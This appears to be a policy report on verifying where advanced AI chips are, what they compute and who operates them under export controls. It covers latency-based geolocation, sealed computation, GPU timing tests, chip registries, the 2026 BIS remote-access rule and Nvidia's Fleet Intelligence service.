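A private connection can make a chip seem nearer than it is. IAPS discusses "dark fibre", installed cable with unused capacity that companies can lease, which avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Designers of location methods have often assumed that nobody would use such a link, so IAPS found no calculations of how much an adversary could gain from one.

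The table gives a rough calculation for a chip in Shenzhen that answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. It assumes perfectly straight links with no equipment delays, which is the best case for the owner. The nearest part of China, Hainan, is 1,870 km from the landmark, so any calculated distance below that would wrongly place the chip outside China.

| Connection from Shenzhen | Round trip | Estimate at typical internet speed | Bound at fibre speed | Bound at vacuum speed |
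|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical internet route | 37.5 ms | 2,500 km | 3,750 km | 5,630 km |
| Direct private fibre | 25 ms | 1,670 km | 2,500 km | 3,750 km |
| Link at close to vacuum speed | 16.7 ms | 1,110 km | 1,670 km | 2,500 km |

An owner with private fibre can defeat the estimate, but both bounds still hold. To defeat the fibre-speed bound, the owner would need a link faster than ordinary fibre, such as radio or laser. IAPS thinks this would take a lot of effort and might not work, because switching the signal between fibre and another medium takes time. Records of the signal's route might also reveal what the owner had done.

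Hollow-core fibre could weaken this defence, because it would let an adversary send signals at close to vacuum speed without switching to radio or laser links. Kon and colleagues describe it as expensive and not yet widely installed. If it became common on routes out of China, regulators would have to use the vacuum-speed bound and accept more false alarms.

### Compromised landmarks

A dishonest landmark can report a round trip shorter than the real one, which the chip's owner can't do from the chip's end of the connection. The resulting circle may exclude the chip's true position. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a cyberattack on a landmark's clock could have the same effect.

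IAPS cites a 2021 study by Jiang and colleagues in which an adversary who manipulated a third of the landmarks moved the estimated location by about 700 km. This is another older result that applies only to a particular method. An error of that size might not matter near Kuala Lumpur, but it could easily hide a border crossing in Korea or on the Baltic coast.

Schemes such as *BFT-PoLoc* tolerate some dishonest landmarks, but an export check can use a simpler rule. If the regulator believes that at most two landmarks are dishonest, it can require measurements from three landmarks to each rule out China, since at least one of the three must be honest. The three landmarks should have different operators and software, so that one break-in doesn't compromise them all.

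Distant landmarks are a poor substitute for nearby ones. If the only landmark near Kuala Lumpur gave a false reading, landmarks in Europe or America might not expose it, because slow replies to them would produce circles wide enough to include both Malaysia and China.

Landmarks inside a restricted country also carry more risk, because its government can physically access them. IAPS notes that they would help locate chips more precisely. But they aren't needed to show that a chip is outside the country, because only a fast reply to a landmark outside the country can show that.

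### Gdansk and Kaliningrad

IAPS describes how a company could register chips in one country and run them in another, using the example of Gdansk, in Poland, and Kaliningrad, in a Russian exclave about 100 km away. It estimates that leasing private fibre between the two cities would cost roughly $7,800 to $117,000 a month, so the expense would not deter a serious smuggler.

Suppose a chip registered in Gdansk answers a landmark there in 2 milliseconds. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 200 km of the landmark, a range that includes both the registered address and Kaliningrad, in Russia. If the regulator checks only whether the timing is consistent with the address, a chip smuggled to Kaliningrad could pass. To rule out Russia, the regulator needs a bound shorter than the distance from the landmark to the Russian border.

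The border is only about 65 km from Gdansk, so a reply would have to reach the landmark within 0.65 milliseconds at the speed of light in fibre, or 0.43 in a vacuum. A GPU that took a millisecond to sign would fail even if it were next to the landmark. It is therefore almost as hard here to show that a chip is "not in a forbidden country" as to show that it is in a particular city, whereas in Kuala Lumpur the former is fairly easy.

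Showing that a chip is in a particular building is harder still. To show that it is within 100 metres of a landmark, a verifier would need to have the landmark on the site and complete the whole exchange within a microsecond, assuming signals travel at fibre speed. GPS is accurate to within a few metres in good conditions, but IAPS cites an experiment that faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and real signals may not reach a chip inside a data centre.

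| Adversary | "This chip is not in Russia" | "This chip is in this building in Gdansk" |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial, such as an established cloud company | Ordinary timings and company records are probably enough | GPS and company records may be enough, because the company fears discovery |
| Covertly adversarial, such as a shell company that resells chips | A landmark in Gdansk, a strict time limit and a GPU that signs very quickly | A landmark on the site with microsecond timing, or a visit |
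| Openly adversarial, such as a state intelligence agency | Vacuum-speed limits, several independent landmarks and a key that a state laboratory can't extract | Nobody has demonstrated a remote method for a GPU |

IAPS expects even an imperfect system to deter most covert adversaries, because they would have to keep their false locations plausible all the time. But it doesn't expect delay-based methods to locate every chip held by a covert or open adversary. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, instead of trying to make it impossible. That standard is reasonable for a shell company with something to lose, but less useful against a state that doesn't mind discovery, unless other states are prepared to act on the tampering it reveals.

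A register of chips and their declared locations would also limit which chips a smuggler could use. To run chips secretly in Kaliningrad, a smuggler would need chips registered somewhere close enough to make the timings believable, such as Gdansk. The timings would be much harder to explain if the chips were registered in Lisbon. Regulators could therefore concentrate their landmarks and investigators on the few places where a false address would be believable.

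## Dating a computation

Suppose the licence for the 2,000 chips near Kuala Lumpur lets the owner train a weather model but not a large language model. The regulator asks what chip 4471 was doing on 3 March. The owner produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training. Chip 4471 has signed the checkpoint's hash, along with a clock reading of 14:25 that day.

If the key and the clock are sound, the chip signed the hash at 14:25. But the training could have happened in January on another company's chips. An owner with a stock of old weather checkpoints could have the chip sign one every afternoon and use the chip for a language model the rest of the time.

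### Earliest and latest times

The regulator can estimate bounds on when a record was made without a clock on the chip. It can establish the earliest possible time if the record includes a random number published at a known time. For example, if a public service releases a new number every hour, nobody can know the 09:00 number at 08:59, so any record that contains it was made after 09:00. A nonce provides the same evidence to a single verifier, but a public number works for everyone and doesn't require a request.

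The limit applies only to whatever depends on the number. The owner can hash the 09:00 number together with a January checkpoint, which produces a new hash without any new training. The number can date the training only if it affects the training itself, for example by setting the order in which the model sees its data. Someone then has to rerun some of the training steps to check that it did.

To establish the latest time at which a checkpoint could have been produced, its owner can submit its hash to a time-stamping authority. *RFC 3161* (Adams, 2001), the internet standard for such services, describes the authority's timestamp as evidence that the data existed before a particular time. The authority never sees the checkpoint, and the owner can't substitute a different one later.

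The regulator has to trust the authority not to backdate its signatures. A public append-only log reduces this problem if outsiders keep copies, because they would notice a new entry inserted among last month's. An owner needs only the latest possible time of a computation to show that a model already existed when a ban took effect, but also needs the earliest possible time to show that chips were busy with permitted work on a certain day.

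### A training run on 3 March

In this example, the owner says that 64 of the chips trained the weather model from 09:00 to 14:20.

| Time | Event | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 08:50 | The owner lodges the hash of checkpoint A | A existed by 08:50 |
| 09:00 | The public service releases a random number | Anything that depends on the number is from after 09:00 |
| 09:00 to 14:20 | By the owner's account, 64 chips train the model from A to B, with the number setting the order of the data | Nothing yet |
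| 14:25 | Chip 4471 signs the hash of checkpoint B | The chip received the hash |
| 14:30 | The owner lodges the hash of checkpoint B | B existed by 14:30 |

The regulator later reruns the training, or a sample of it if the owner also lodged checkpoints in between, and finds that it leads from A to B. The training must therefore have happened between 09:00 and 14:30.

The computation could have taken less time than that. Sixty-four chips working for 5 hours and 20 minutes provide about 341 chip-hours. If 1,024 chips shared the work perfectly, they would finish in 20 minutes and could spend the other five hours on a language model. The regulator could force the owner to spread the work over the day by asking for a checkpoint every ten minutes, each using a new random number. But 1,024 chips would need only about 38 seconds of every ten minutes to do the work for each checkpoint.

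The evidence also doesn't show that chip 4471 took part. The training could have run abroad, and the owner could have copied checkpoint B to Malaysia afterwards. The signature at 14:25 doesn't rule this out, because the chip could sign the checkpoint's hash without having processed the checkpoint. An H100 includes the verifier's 32-byte nonce in its signed report, and a standard hash is also 32 bytes long, so the owner could submit the hash as the nonce.

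### What a trusted clock and key add

A component inside chip 4471 could supply the missing facts if it observed the training and signed a record of it. The record might contain hashes of the program and both checkpoints, the number of operations, and readings from a trusted clock at the start and end of the training. The regulator could then conclude that this chip did this work between, say, 09:04 and 14:20, and could tell from the number of operations how busy the chip was.

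This conclusion holds only if the component observes the computation directly. If it signs what the owner's software reports, the signature is genuine but the record is no more reliable than the owner's own claims. The H100's attestation report has no entry for the computation.

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think that security features built into AI chips could eventually make the chips log traces of their activity. They expect this approach to leave smaller margins of error than external monitoring. But they list a basic part of it as unsolved, because even trustworthy system software may not be able to tell what a program does, or where the model and data are, if the owner has disguised them.

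Without such a component, a verifier needs other evidence of the work. It could isolate the running program, record the data that goes in and out, or give the chip a task and see whether something else slows that task down.

### Sealed computation

A proposal called sealed computation aims to certify the period and region in which an AI model produced an answer, the chip it ran on, and whether suitable monitoring was in place. The program that runs the model, called the workload, is untrusted and can stay secret. A second program on the same machine, called the embassy, is trusted and can cut the workload off from the outside world.

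1. The user encrypts a prompt so that opening it takes two keys, one held by the workload and one by the embassy. The request also contains a nonce.
2. The workload asks the embassy to seal it. The embassy blocks its connections, gives it the missing key, and signs a statement of the time, the location and the state of the system.
3. The workload opens the prompt, computes an answer and gives the embassy the answer's hash.
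4. The embassy signs a second statement, containing the hash and the time, and restores the connections.
5. The user receives the answer with both statements and checks the signatures, the hash, the nonce and the system's reported state.

Before the seal, the workload can't read the prompt, so it can't prepare an answer or send the prompt to another computer. While the seal is in place, no other computer can help because nothing can come in. After the seal, the workload can't change the answer without changing the hash. Blocking outgoing data serves a different purpose, to keep secrets from leaking. A stricter version also resets the workload's memory afterwards so it can't pass the secrets on later.

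The certificate dates the sealed session, during which the workload might wait a minute before starting or return a stored sentence without using the GPU. The certificate therefore gives only upper limits on how long the work took and how much hardware it used. For other details, the embassy reads the identifiers of the machine's chips and times signals to distant servers. The designers also want the embassy to monitor the model's internal activity for signs of particular capabilities, but they are still working on methods efficient enough to do this.

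A user who doesn't trust the embassy's clock can still date the session. If the prompt goes out at 10:00:00 and the answer arrives at 10:00:08, the work on the prompt happened within those eight seconds, provided the embassy kept its key secret until the seal was in place.

The designers aim for a negligible burden on data centres but give no measurements. Ordinary requests run as before. Sealed requests could be inefficient for large models, because commercial services process many users' prompts together and add new ones as they arrive, which a sealed workload can't do. If a model runs across several servers, the seal would also have to enclose all of them.

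The main weakness is that the embassy runs on the owner's machine. An owner who altered the operating system could try to make the machine's TPM report the approved version anyway. The designers address this by publishing the embassy's code for inspection and running everything inside a trusted execution environment. They concede that researchers have repeatedly broken such environments and that some states probably have unpublished attacks, so for now they assume that no motivated state is interfering.

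A hospital could probably accept that assumption, but the regulator has less reason to, given how cheaply researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD servers. Sealed computation also covers only the answers that somebody requests a certificate for, and an owner secretly training a language model would not request one.

### Recording network traffic and rerunning samples

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that rival states will never trust each other's chips. Its proposed system therefore records the data that enters and leaves the servers and requires nothing from the AI chips.

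A network tap, a device that copies traffic, would sit on each connection to a group of perhaps a few hundred chips. The tap would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner keeps the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching traffic to a small, isolated set of computers inside the data centre. At least three separate computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party, reconstruct the request, rerun the computation and compare the results, and only their verdict leaves the building. They can use a fast but untrusted machine for the heavy calculation, as long as that machine has no access to the answer the owner claimed.

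The taps don't send timestamps, because a dishonest verifier could build taps that hid stolen data in the timestamps' last digits. Instead, both sides record when each hash arrives. The owner may also release the hashes in batches or at random moments, so their timing can't carry secrets either. If a batch went out every ten minutes, the regulator could date the traffic only to within about ten minutes.

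This dates the traffic rather than the computation. A forecast that leaves the servers at 14:20 may have been computed in January and stored, unless it answers an unpredictable question that arrived at 14:15. Cankaya expects the evidence to link each run of a model to the hardware that processed it. But a tap at the edge of a group can only show which group processed the run, so the regulator would still not know whether chip 4471 did.

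Sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and every check of a false record exposes it, then *n* random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching an owner who falsifies 1 per cent of the records. For the same chance of catching one who falsifies 0.1 per cent, it needs about 3,000 checks. These figures don't depend on the total number of records.

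Cankaya also considers replacing the isolated computers with zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the owner prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data. These proofs are slow to produce, and one for a model with 13 billion parameters takes a GPU about 13 minutes. In Cankaya's example, a company with 200,000 GPUs uses 100 of them to produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs pass, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the day's requests broke the rules. The company handles 17 billion requests a day, so nearly 5 million could still have broken them. This level of checking may be enough to detect a large operation, but it would easily miss a small one.

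Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent, but nobody has built it. The system would also need guards and inspectors to make sure no cable bypasses the taps, so the verifier could no longer avoid visiting the data centre.

Rerunning a computation exactly is hard because GPUs round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The owner therefore has to record the type of hardware, the software versions, how the work was divided among the chips, and how many requests were processed together. In an online comment on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a reader objected that one unpredictable component anywhere in the system would prevent an exact match. The reader expected the cost of avoiding this to drive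 both honest and dishonest users to unmonitored chips.

Cankaya replied that popular software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this but thought training would be much harder. Cankaya agreed that training is a different problem and suggested starting with finished models. Making training repeatable may be less of a burden than the reader feared, since DeepSeek and Thinking Machines reportedly use exactly repeatable software for their own training runs, and Thinking Machines puts the slowdown at 5 per cent. Even so, the weather model's owner could not yet use the system to date the 3 March training run.

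The same reader's objection about false alarms is harder to answer. Some checks require software to judge what a computation was for, and it will sometimes be wrong. If one in a thousand of the 11,000 daily checks raised a false alarm, the verifier would have 11 to investigate every day, and a cheater could hope the verifier would learn to ignore them. Cankaya's draft acknowledges the problem and calls for tests to identify typical false alarms and an agreed procedure for investigating them, but it doesn't specify the procedure. False alarms are a smaller problem for dating a computation than for judging its purpose, because traffic either matches the hash the verifier received that day or it doesn't.

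### Timed puzzles and memory tests

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) studies what a verifier can learn when it trusts neither the GPU nor the server. The verifier sends the GPU a task containing a nonce, checks the answer and measures how long the GPU took. A GPU that is busy with something else takes longer.

| Method | Task | Tested on | Result |
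|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try many inputs until one has a hash below a set target | T4 | Solution times varied widely, and rose when a language model ran on the same GPU |
| Sequential delay | Square a number again and again, with each step needing the last result | T4 | Times were far more consistent, and language models changed them visibly |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large random matrices until the hash of a product is below a target | H100 | Larger language models caused longer delays |
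| Memory residency | Hash random data that should be in the GPU's own memory | H100 | Answers took over 350 ms longer when the data was elsewhere |

The T4 is an older and much smaller data-centre GPU than the H100. The first three methods stress different parts of a GPU. Matrix multiplication is probably the most relevant to AI, because it uses the tensor cores, the specialised units that do most of the arithmetic in large models.

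A single slow proof-of-work answer is weak evidence, because the time taken to find a solution depends partly on luck. Solution times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so even the average of 20 solution times has a standard error of about 22 per cent of the mean. Monfared and colleagues recommend using at least about 20 solution times for each decision.

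The verifier can check a matrix product, *C* = *AB*, without repeating the multiplication. It picks a random list of zeros and ones, *r*, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, allowing for small rounding errors. A wrong product passes one check at most half the time, so it passes five at most once in 32. For the matrices in the H100 test, which had 32,768 rows and columns, five checks take about 2,000 times fewer multiplications than computing *AB* in the ordinary way.

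For the memory test, the verifier fills 60 GB of the H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, up to two minutes apart, it sends a nonce for the GPU to hash together with that data. An owner who needed the space for a model could move the data to the server's main memory, but the GPU would then have to fetch it over a slower connection. This would add a delay of more than 350 milliseconds. A message between Kuala Lumpur and a nearby landmark takes only about 5 milliseconds, so the regulator could probably detect the delay from outside the data centre. When Monfared and colleagues ran a 72-billion-parameter language model, it pushed some of the random data out of the GPU's memory, and they could detect this from the delay.

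All four methods date the verifier's own task precisely, since the GPU must have done it between receiving the nonce and returning the answer. They reveal much less about the owner's work. A quick reply to the memory test at 14:15 would suggest that the GPU was not running a very large model then. A slow reply to a puzzle would suggest that the GPU was busy, but would not show whether it was running a weather model or a language model. The methods are therefore more useful for checking that a chip is idle than for dating a particular training run.

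In ten-minute tests alongside language models, the three puzzles ran continuously and used noticeably more power. The proof-of-work and delay puzzles also slowed the models. The memory test added almost no power use and hardly affected the models' speed, but it reserves 60 GB on a GPU that normally has 80 GB. An owner who wanted to run a large model legitimately would have to give up most of the chip's memory, but an owner who had declared the chip idle would lose nothing.

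The most serious objection is that another GPU of the same model could do the tasks while chip 4471 trained the language model. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on rounding errors, but it identifies only a GPU's model. They accept substitution by an identical GPU and describe their measurements as indicators of activity rather than proof of it. They also set no threshold for a suspicious delay and don't report how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss a busy GPU.

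The regulator could make substitution harder by testing all 2,000 chips at the same moment. The owner would then need a spare GPU for every chip in secret use, which might deter a small company but not a smuggler who already had a stock of unregistered chips.

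## Identifying who operates the chip

US export rules restrict who may use a chip as well as where it may go. Any of five parties could count as the user of chip 4471.

| Role | What the party does | Party in this example | Where the regulator would find its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Holds legal title to the chip | A leasing company in Singapore | Sales records |
| Data-centre host | Provides the building, power and cooling | A property company near Kuala Lumpur | The lease |
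| Operator | Controls what the chip runs | A Malaysian cloud company | The service contract |
| Cloud customer | Rents computing time | A software start-up in Jakarta | The customer account |
| Ultimate beneficiary | Gets the benefit of the work | The start-up's parent company in Shanghai | Share registers, if they are accurate |

The operator decides whose programs run on the chip and can stop them. A customer that rents a whole server and administers it alone takes over much of this role.

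The chip's signature doesn't identify any of the five. The factory fixed the key before any of them had the chip, and the key stays the same if the leasing company sells the chip or the cloud company finds a new customer. If the Shanghai company bought the start-up, no one could tell by comparing the chip's replies from before and after the purchase.

The manufacturer's certificate links the key to a serial number. To identify the operator, the regulator also depends on the records listed in the table, which people keep and can falsify or leave incomplete.

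### A chip registry

Some data centres buy chips directly from Nvidia, while others buy them from server builders such as Dell or from small resellers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives licence applications and export filings, but these show cumulative shipments, not what a site holds today. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS set up a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners.

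To follow chip 4471 through all five roles, the registry would need more fields. Each entry could include the chip's public key, the owner's company registration number, the declared site, the host, the operator, the export licence and the date of every change. The public key is important because a smuggler can move a serial-number label to another chip, but would have to extract the matching private key to transfer it.

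The registry would most easily go out of date when chips are resold. One remedy would be to require both seller and buyer to sign each transfer, and to hold the seller responsible for the chip until the buyer signs. This would give an established company a strong reason to report the sale, but not a shell company whose owners plan to dissolve it soon.

If BIS held the registry, it could require US exporters to report, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that re-exporters and governments everywhere would cooperate. Nvidia could hold it instead, but would then be keeping records about its own customers. Under a treaty, each side might want its own copy, with both sides approving every change.

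An accurate registry entry proves that a named company accepted responsibility for a chip on a certain date. A front company can register chips truthfully, under its own name and at the correct address, and still hide who paid for them, because the registry has no field for that information.

### Certificates for facilities and operators

An auditor could visit a data centre, install a tamper-resistant device with its own key, and certify that key as belonging to the facility. The device would sign the regulator's nonce together with the chip's reply. This would show that the reply passed through the certified device, but the chip could be elsewhere unless the timing ruled that out. A front company could also rent space in a certified building, so identifying the facility might not reveal who operates the chip.

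Researchers have worked on a similar problem for confidential virtual machines, rented machines whose memory the processor encrypts to keep the cloud provider from reading it. Ordinary attestation shows that the processor is genuine, but not whose building it is in. This matters to the customer because someone with physical access to the processor may be able to extract its keys.

A design called Data Center Execution Assurance uses a "proof of cloud" to identify who operates a server. The provider certifies a key for each server's TPM. The customer receives one signed statement from the processor about the virtual machine and another from the TPM about the server, and checks that both refer to the same physical machine. The customer has to trust the provider to issue certificates honestly, but doesn't have to trust it not to access the customer's data.

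The proof shows that a virtual machine is running on a server that the provider has certified as its own. It identifies a particular building only if the provider's certificate does. For the Malaysian chips, the regulator would also have to link the proof to the GPU's own attestation. The proof could be very useful to a hospital that trusts a large cloud company, but it is less useful to the regulator, who may be investigating the provider that issues the certificates. A front company that rents from an honest provider also gets a genuine proof of cloud, because the proof does not identify the tenant.

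The operator could also sign with its own key, which a certificate authority would certify after checking the company's identity. If the regulator sends a nonce *n*, the chip and the operator return

*s*₁ = Sign(*sk*_chip, *n* ‖ report) and *s*₂ = Sign(*sk*_operator, *n* ‖ *s*₁ ‖ account),

where "account" is the customer's account number. The second signature shows that someone with the operator's key vouched for this reply and this account. It doesn't show that the operator controls the chip, because anyone who receives *s*₁ can sign it. The cloud company could also lend its key to somebody else.

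The operator's signature would mainly help in court, where the operator could not easily deny having named the account. A front company can still give the operator a real account in its own name without disclosing its parent company in Shanghai.

### Checking the people behind the names

Avellar and Grunewald propose several checks on customers and rate how reliably each would detect a violation.

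| Measure | What the checker examines | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced customer checks | Owners, directors, intended use and government blacklists | Medium | Ownership data may be incomplete or old |
| Audits of those checks | Whether the exporter did them properly | Medium | An exporter may fail to report a customer |
| Comparison of declared use with line of business | Company filings and the customer's stated plans | Low | A front company can have a plausible business |
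| Compute-provisioning audits | How much computing each cloud customer received | Medium | A customer can spread its work over several providers |

"Medium" means a sophisticated adversary could still evade the check, and "low" means a moderately resourced one could do so alone. The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgement and do not come from tests.

In an enhanced customer check, the exporter collects the buyer's registration number, shareholders, directors and facility addresses, and compares the names with lists of restricted companies. Software can search corporate filings for hidden links. If Indonesian filings named the Shanghai parent, a check on the start-up would probably reveal the connection. But a nominee shareholder, who holds shares on someone else's behalf, could keep the parent's name out of the filings.

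A more basic problem in this example is that the exporter checks the chips' buyer, the leasing company in Singapore, and the start-up may not become a customer until two years later. Avellar and Grunewald accept that the check works before export and that it cannot monitor what happens afterwards.

Audits deal with exporters who avoid asking about their customers. BIS calls this "self-blinding", such as telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they want the chips for. An accredited auditor would review the exporter's customer checks, and BIS software would compare the audit reports with licences and shipping records to find missing reports. This could catch a careless exporter, but an auditor using the same corporate filings as the exporter will probably miss the same hidden parent company.

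Compute-provisioning audits come closest to the party that actually uses the chips. The cloud company compiles its allocation logs and bills and calculates, for each customer,

total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

For example, an H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in AI training. If the start-up used 500 of them for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the total would be about 5.2 × 10²³ operations. Avellar and Grunewald would let a provider that can't measure utilisation assume a standard figure. If the standard figure were 40 per cent and actual utilisation were 60 per cent, the audit would undercount the operations by a third.

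The audit measures how much compute an account used, but identifying who is behind the account still depends on a customer check. A customer could also keep its usage at each provider low by splitting its work across three providers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

### Cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries

All of this gives cloud companies a good deal of responsibility, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that they should have it. Developers of the most advanced AI models need tens of thousands of chips and often rent them, so a government can reach many developers through a few providers. The paper says providers should secure their infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and, in some cases, cut customers off. It points out that airlines already check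 passengers' identities for governments, and that banks keep records to prevent money laundering.

The comparison with banks is helpful, but it also reveals a conflict of interest. A bank that reports a suspicious client loses that client's business, and the Malaysian cloud company would too. It may have borrowed heavily to lease 2,000 chips and have only one customer large enough to use them all. Some AI companies run their own data centres, so no independent provider can check them. Heim and colleagues say the duties should also cover a company's internal use, but a company's check on itself is much weaker evidence.

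They also warn that AI developers could move to countries with less oversight, and conclude that the scheme needs broad international adoption. The United States has since tried another approach, attaching duties to American chips wherever they are.

### When a barred company rents the chip

Chip 4471 can stay in its licensed building, answer every challenge on time and still run workloads all day for the company in Shanghai. Location checks cannot detect this because the chip has not moved. Remote access is also easier for the company than smuggling, since it needs no false shipping papers or copied keys.

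National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how renting chips to Chinese companies became a business. An October 2023 rule stopped exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but it did not expressly mention renting. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips therefore appeared free to rent them, and demand rose in Southeast Asia. Avellar and Grunewald wrote that, as of July 2026, US export regulations did not directly cover cloud access.

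That changed in November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5. This group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Chip exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

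The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

BIS filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November and published it on 19 November, when it took effect, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. It is an interim final rule, so companies have to comply while BIS is still collecting comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Some data centres that were already supplying restricted companies have 90 days from publication, or until about 17 February, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds it unclear which existing arrangements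 qualify.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's maximum computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100s or H200s. If the 2,000 chips near Kuala Lumpur are H100s, the cloud company would cross the threshold by renting about 38 per cent of them to the start-up. The start-up's headquarters is in Jakarta, but the rule counts the location of its ultimate parent.

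The rule covers access through an intermediary, and a data centre may need permission for chips it already has if it later starts supplying a restricted company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for such a company. The company in Shanghai therefore can't avoid the rule just by having the start-up log in, train the model and send it the result.

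The rule depends on the supplier's "knowledge", which includes being aware that something is highly likely. BIS expects a supplier to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre refuses to give enough information, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. Suppliers may therefore need to know about their customers' customers, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

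This is a considerable change from checking only the leasing company. More companies now have a reason to ask who is behind the start-up, but they still have to find the answer in ownership records. A restricted company might also evade the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of several unrelated providers and using them for separate jobs, since no single provider would see the total. Splitting one training run between two linked sites would not avoid the threshold, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share resources or workloads.

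The rule also ended the Data Center Validated End-User programme, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The programme required members to keep chip inventories and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald had suggested extending the inventory requirement to other data centres so that inspectors would have records to check against.

BIS's legal authority for the rule is disputed. It had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*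 (Li, 2026). But BIS now says its 2023 rule had already prohibited these rentals, according to National Law Review. Nvidia says it is implementing the new rule and supports legislation that would explicitly authorize it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

### The privacy objection

Customers rent computers on the understanding that the provider will not study their work or pass details to a foreign government. A record of how much computing a customer uses can be sensitive even if it contains none of the customer's data. If a drug company's use rose from 50 chips to 1,500 in a week, a competitor who saw the record could guess that the company had started a major project.

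Heim and colleagues reply that providers already have most of the information they need. Providers bill customers and measure how their hardware is used, which is probably enough to estimate how much computing a job used and judge whether it is training a large model or running a finished one. They do not have to read the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues would also limit the checks to customers who use as much computing as the most advanced AI requires, so a hospital running a modest model would normally not be checked.

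This is a good answer for measuring quantities but a less complete one for identity, because the regulator wants to know who owns the customer and the usage figures don't include that. An independent auditor could limit disclosure by examining the Malaysian company's customer list and telling the chip supplier only whether any customer has a restricted parent company. The auditor would still see every name, and the supplier would have to trust the auditor's report.

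The exemption for recommender systems is harder to reconcile with privacy. If the company in Shanghai rents 1,500 chips and says it is training a system to recommend shoes, the cloud company can see from its own records that a large training job is running. To confirm what the job is for, the cloud company may need to look at the model or the data. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that providers can't currently verify such details without direct access to customers' code and data. They hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove these details without revealing the rest of their code and data.

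## Nvidia's location service and the US rules around it

The cloud company near Kuala Lumpur will soon have to answer to Nvidia as well as BIS. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its service for checking which GPUs a company has and where they are. CBS News reports that the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which appears to make it the largest system of its kind in use.

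Nvidia first presented the service as a tool for data-centre managers who want to know which GPUs are overheating, idle or about to fail. Smugglers, unlike these managers, have a reason to feed it false data.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

The service depends on an agent, a program that runs on the same server as the GPUs. Nvidia described the service in May 2026, and Nvidia's *Usage*, part of the agent's manual, adds details. In the Malaysian data centre, the service would work as follows.

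1. The cloud company's administrator installs the agent on each server and enrols it with a code from Nvidia. The administrator can also enter a "compute zone", Nvidia's term for a group of machines in the same place.
2. The agent reads the temperature, power use, utilisation and errors of each GPU. It cannot change the server's settings.
3. The agent sends these readings to Nvidia's cloud service over the internet, at intervals the administrator can adjust.
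4. Once a day, or on request, the agent collects measurements of each supported GPU's firmware and configuration, signed with a key on the GPU. Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service compares them with approved values and returns a pass or a fail.
5. The results appear on a dashboard and in reports that the cloud company can download.

During enrolment, the agent stores separate server addresses for metrics, logs and nonces. This suggests that Nvidia, not the owner, chooses the nonce for the signed check.

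Nvidia's description mentions a GPU signature only for the integrity check. The temperature, utilisation and compute zone come from software on a server that the cloud company controls.

The signed check is also limited to recent chips.

| GPU generation | Can the agent run? | Signed integrity check? |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere (such as the A100) and Ada Lovelace | Yes, according to the agent's manual | No |
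| Hopper (such as the H100) | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes |

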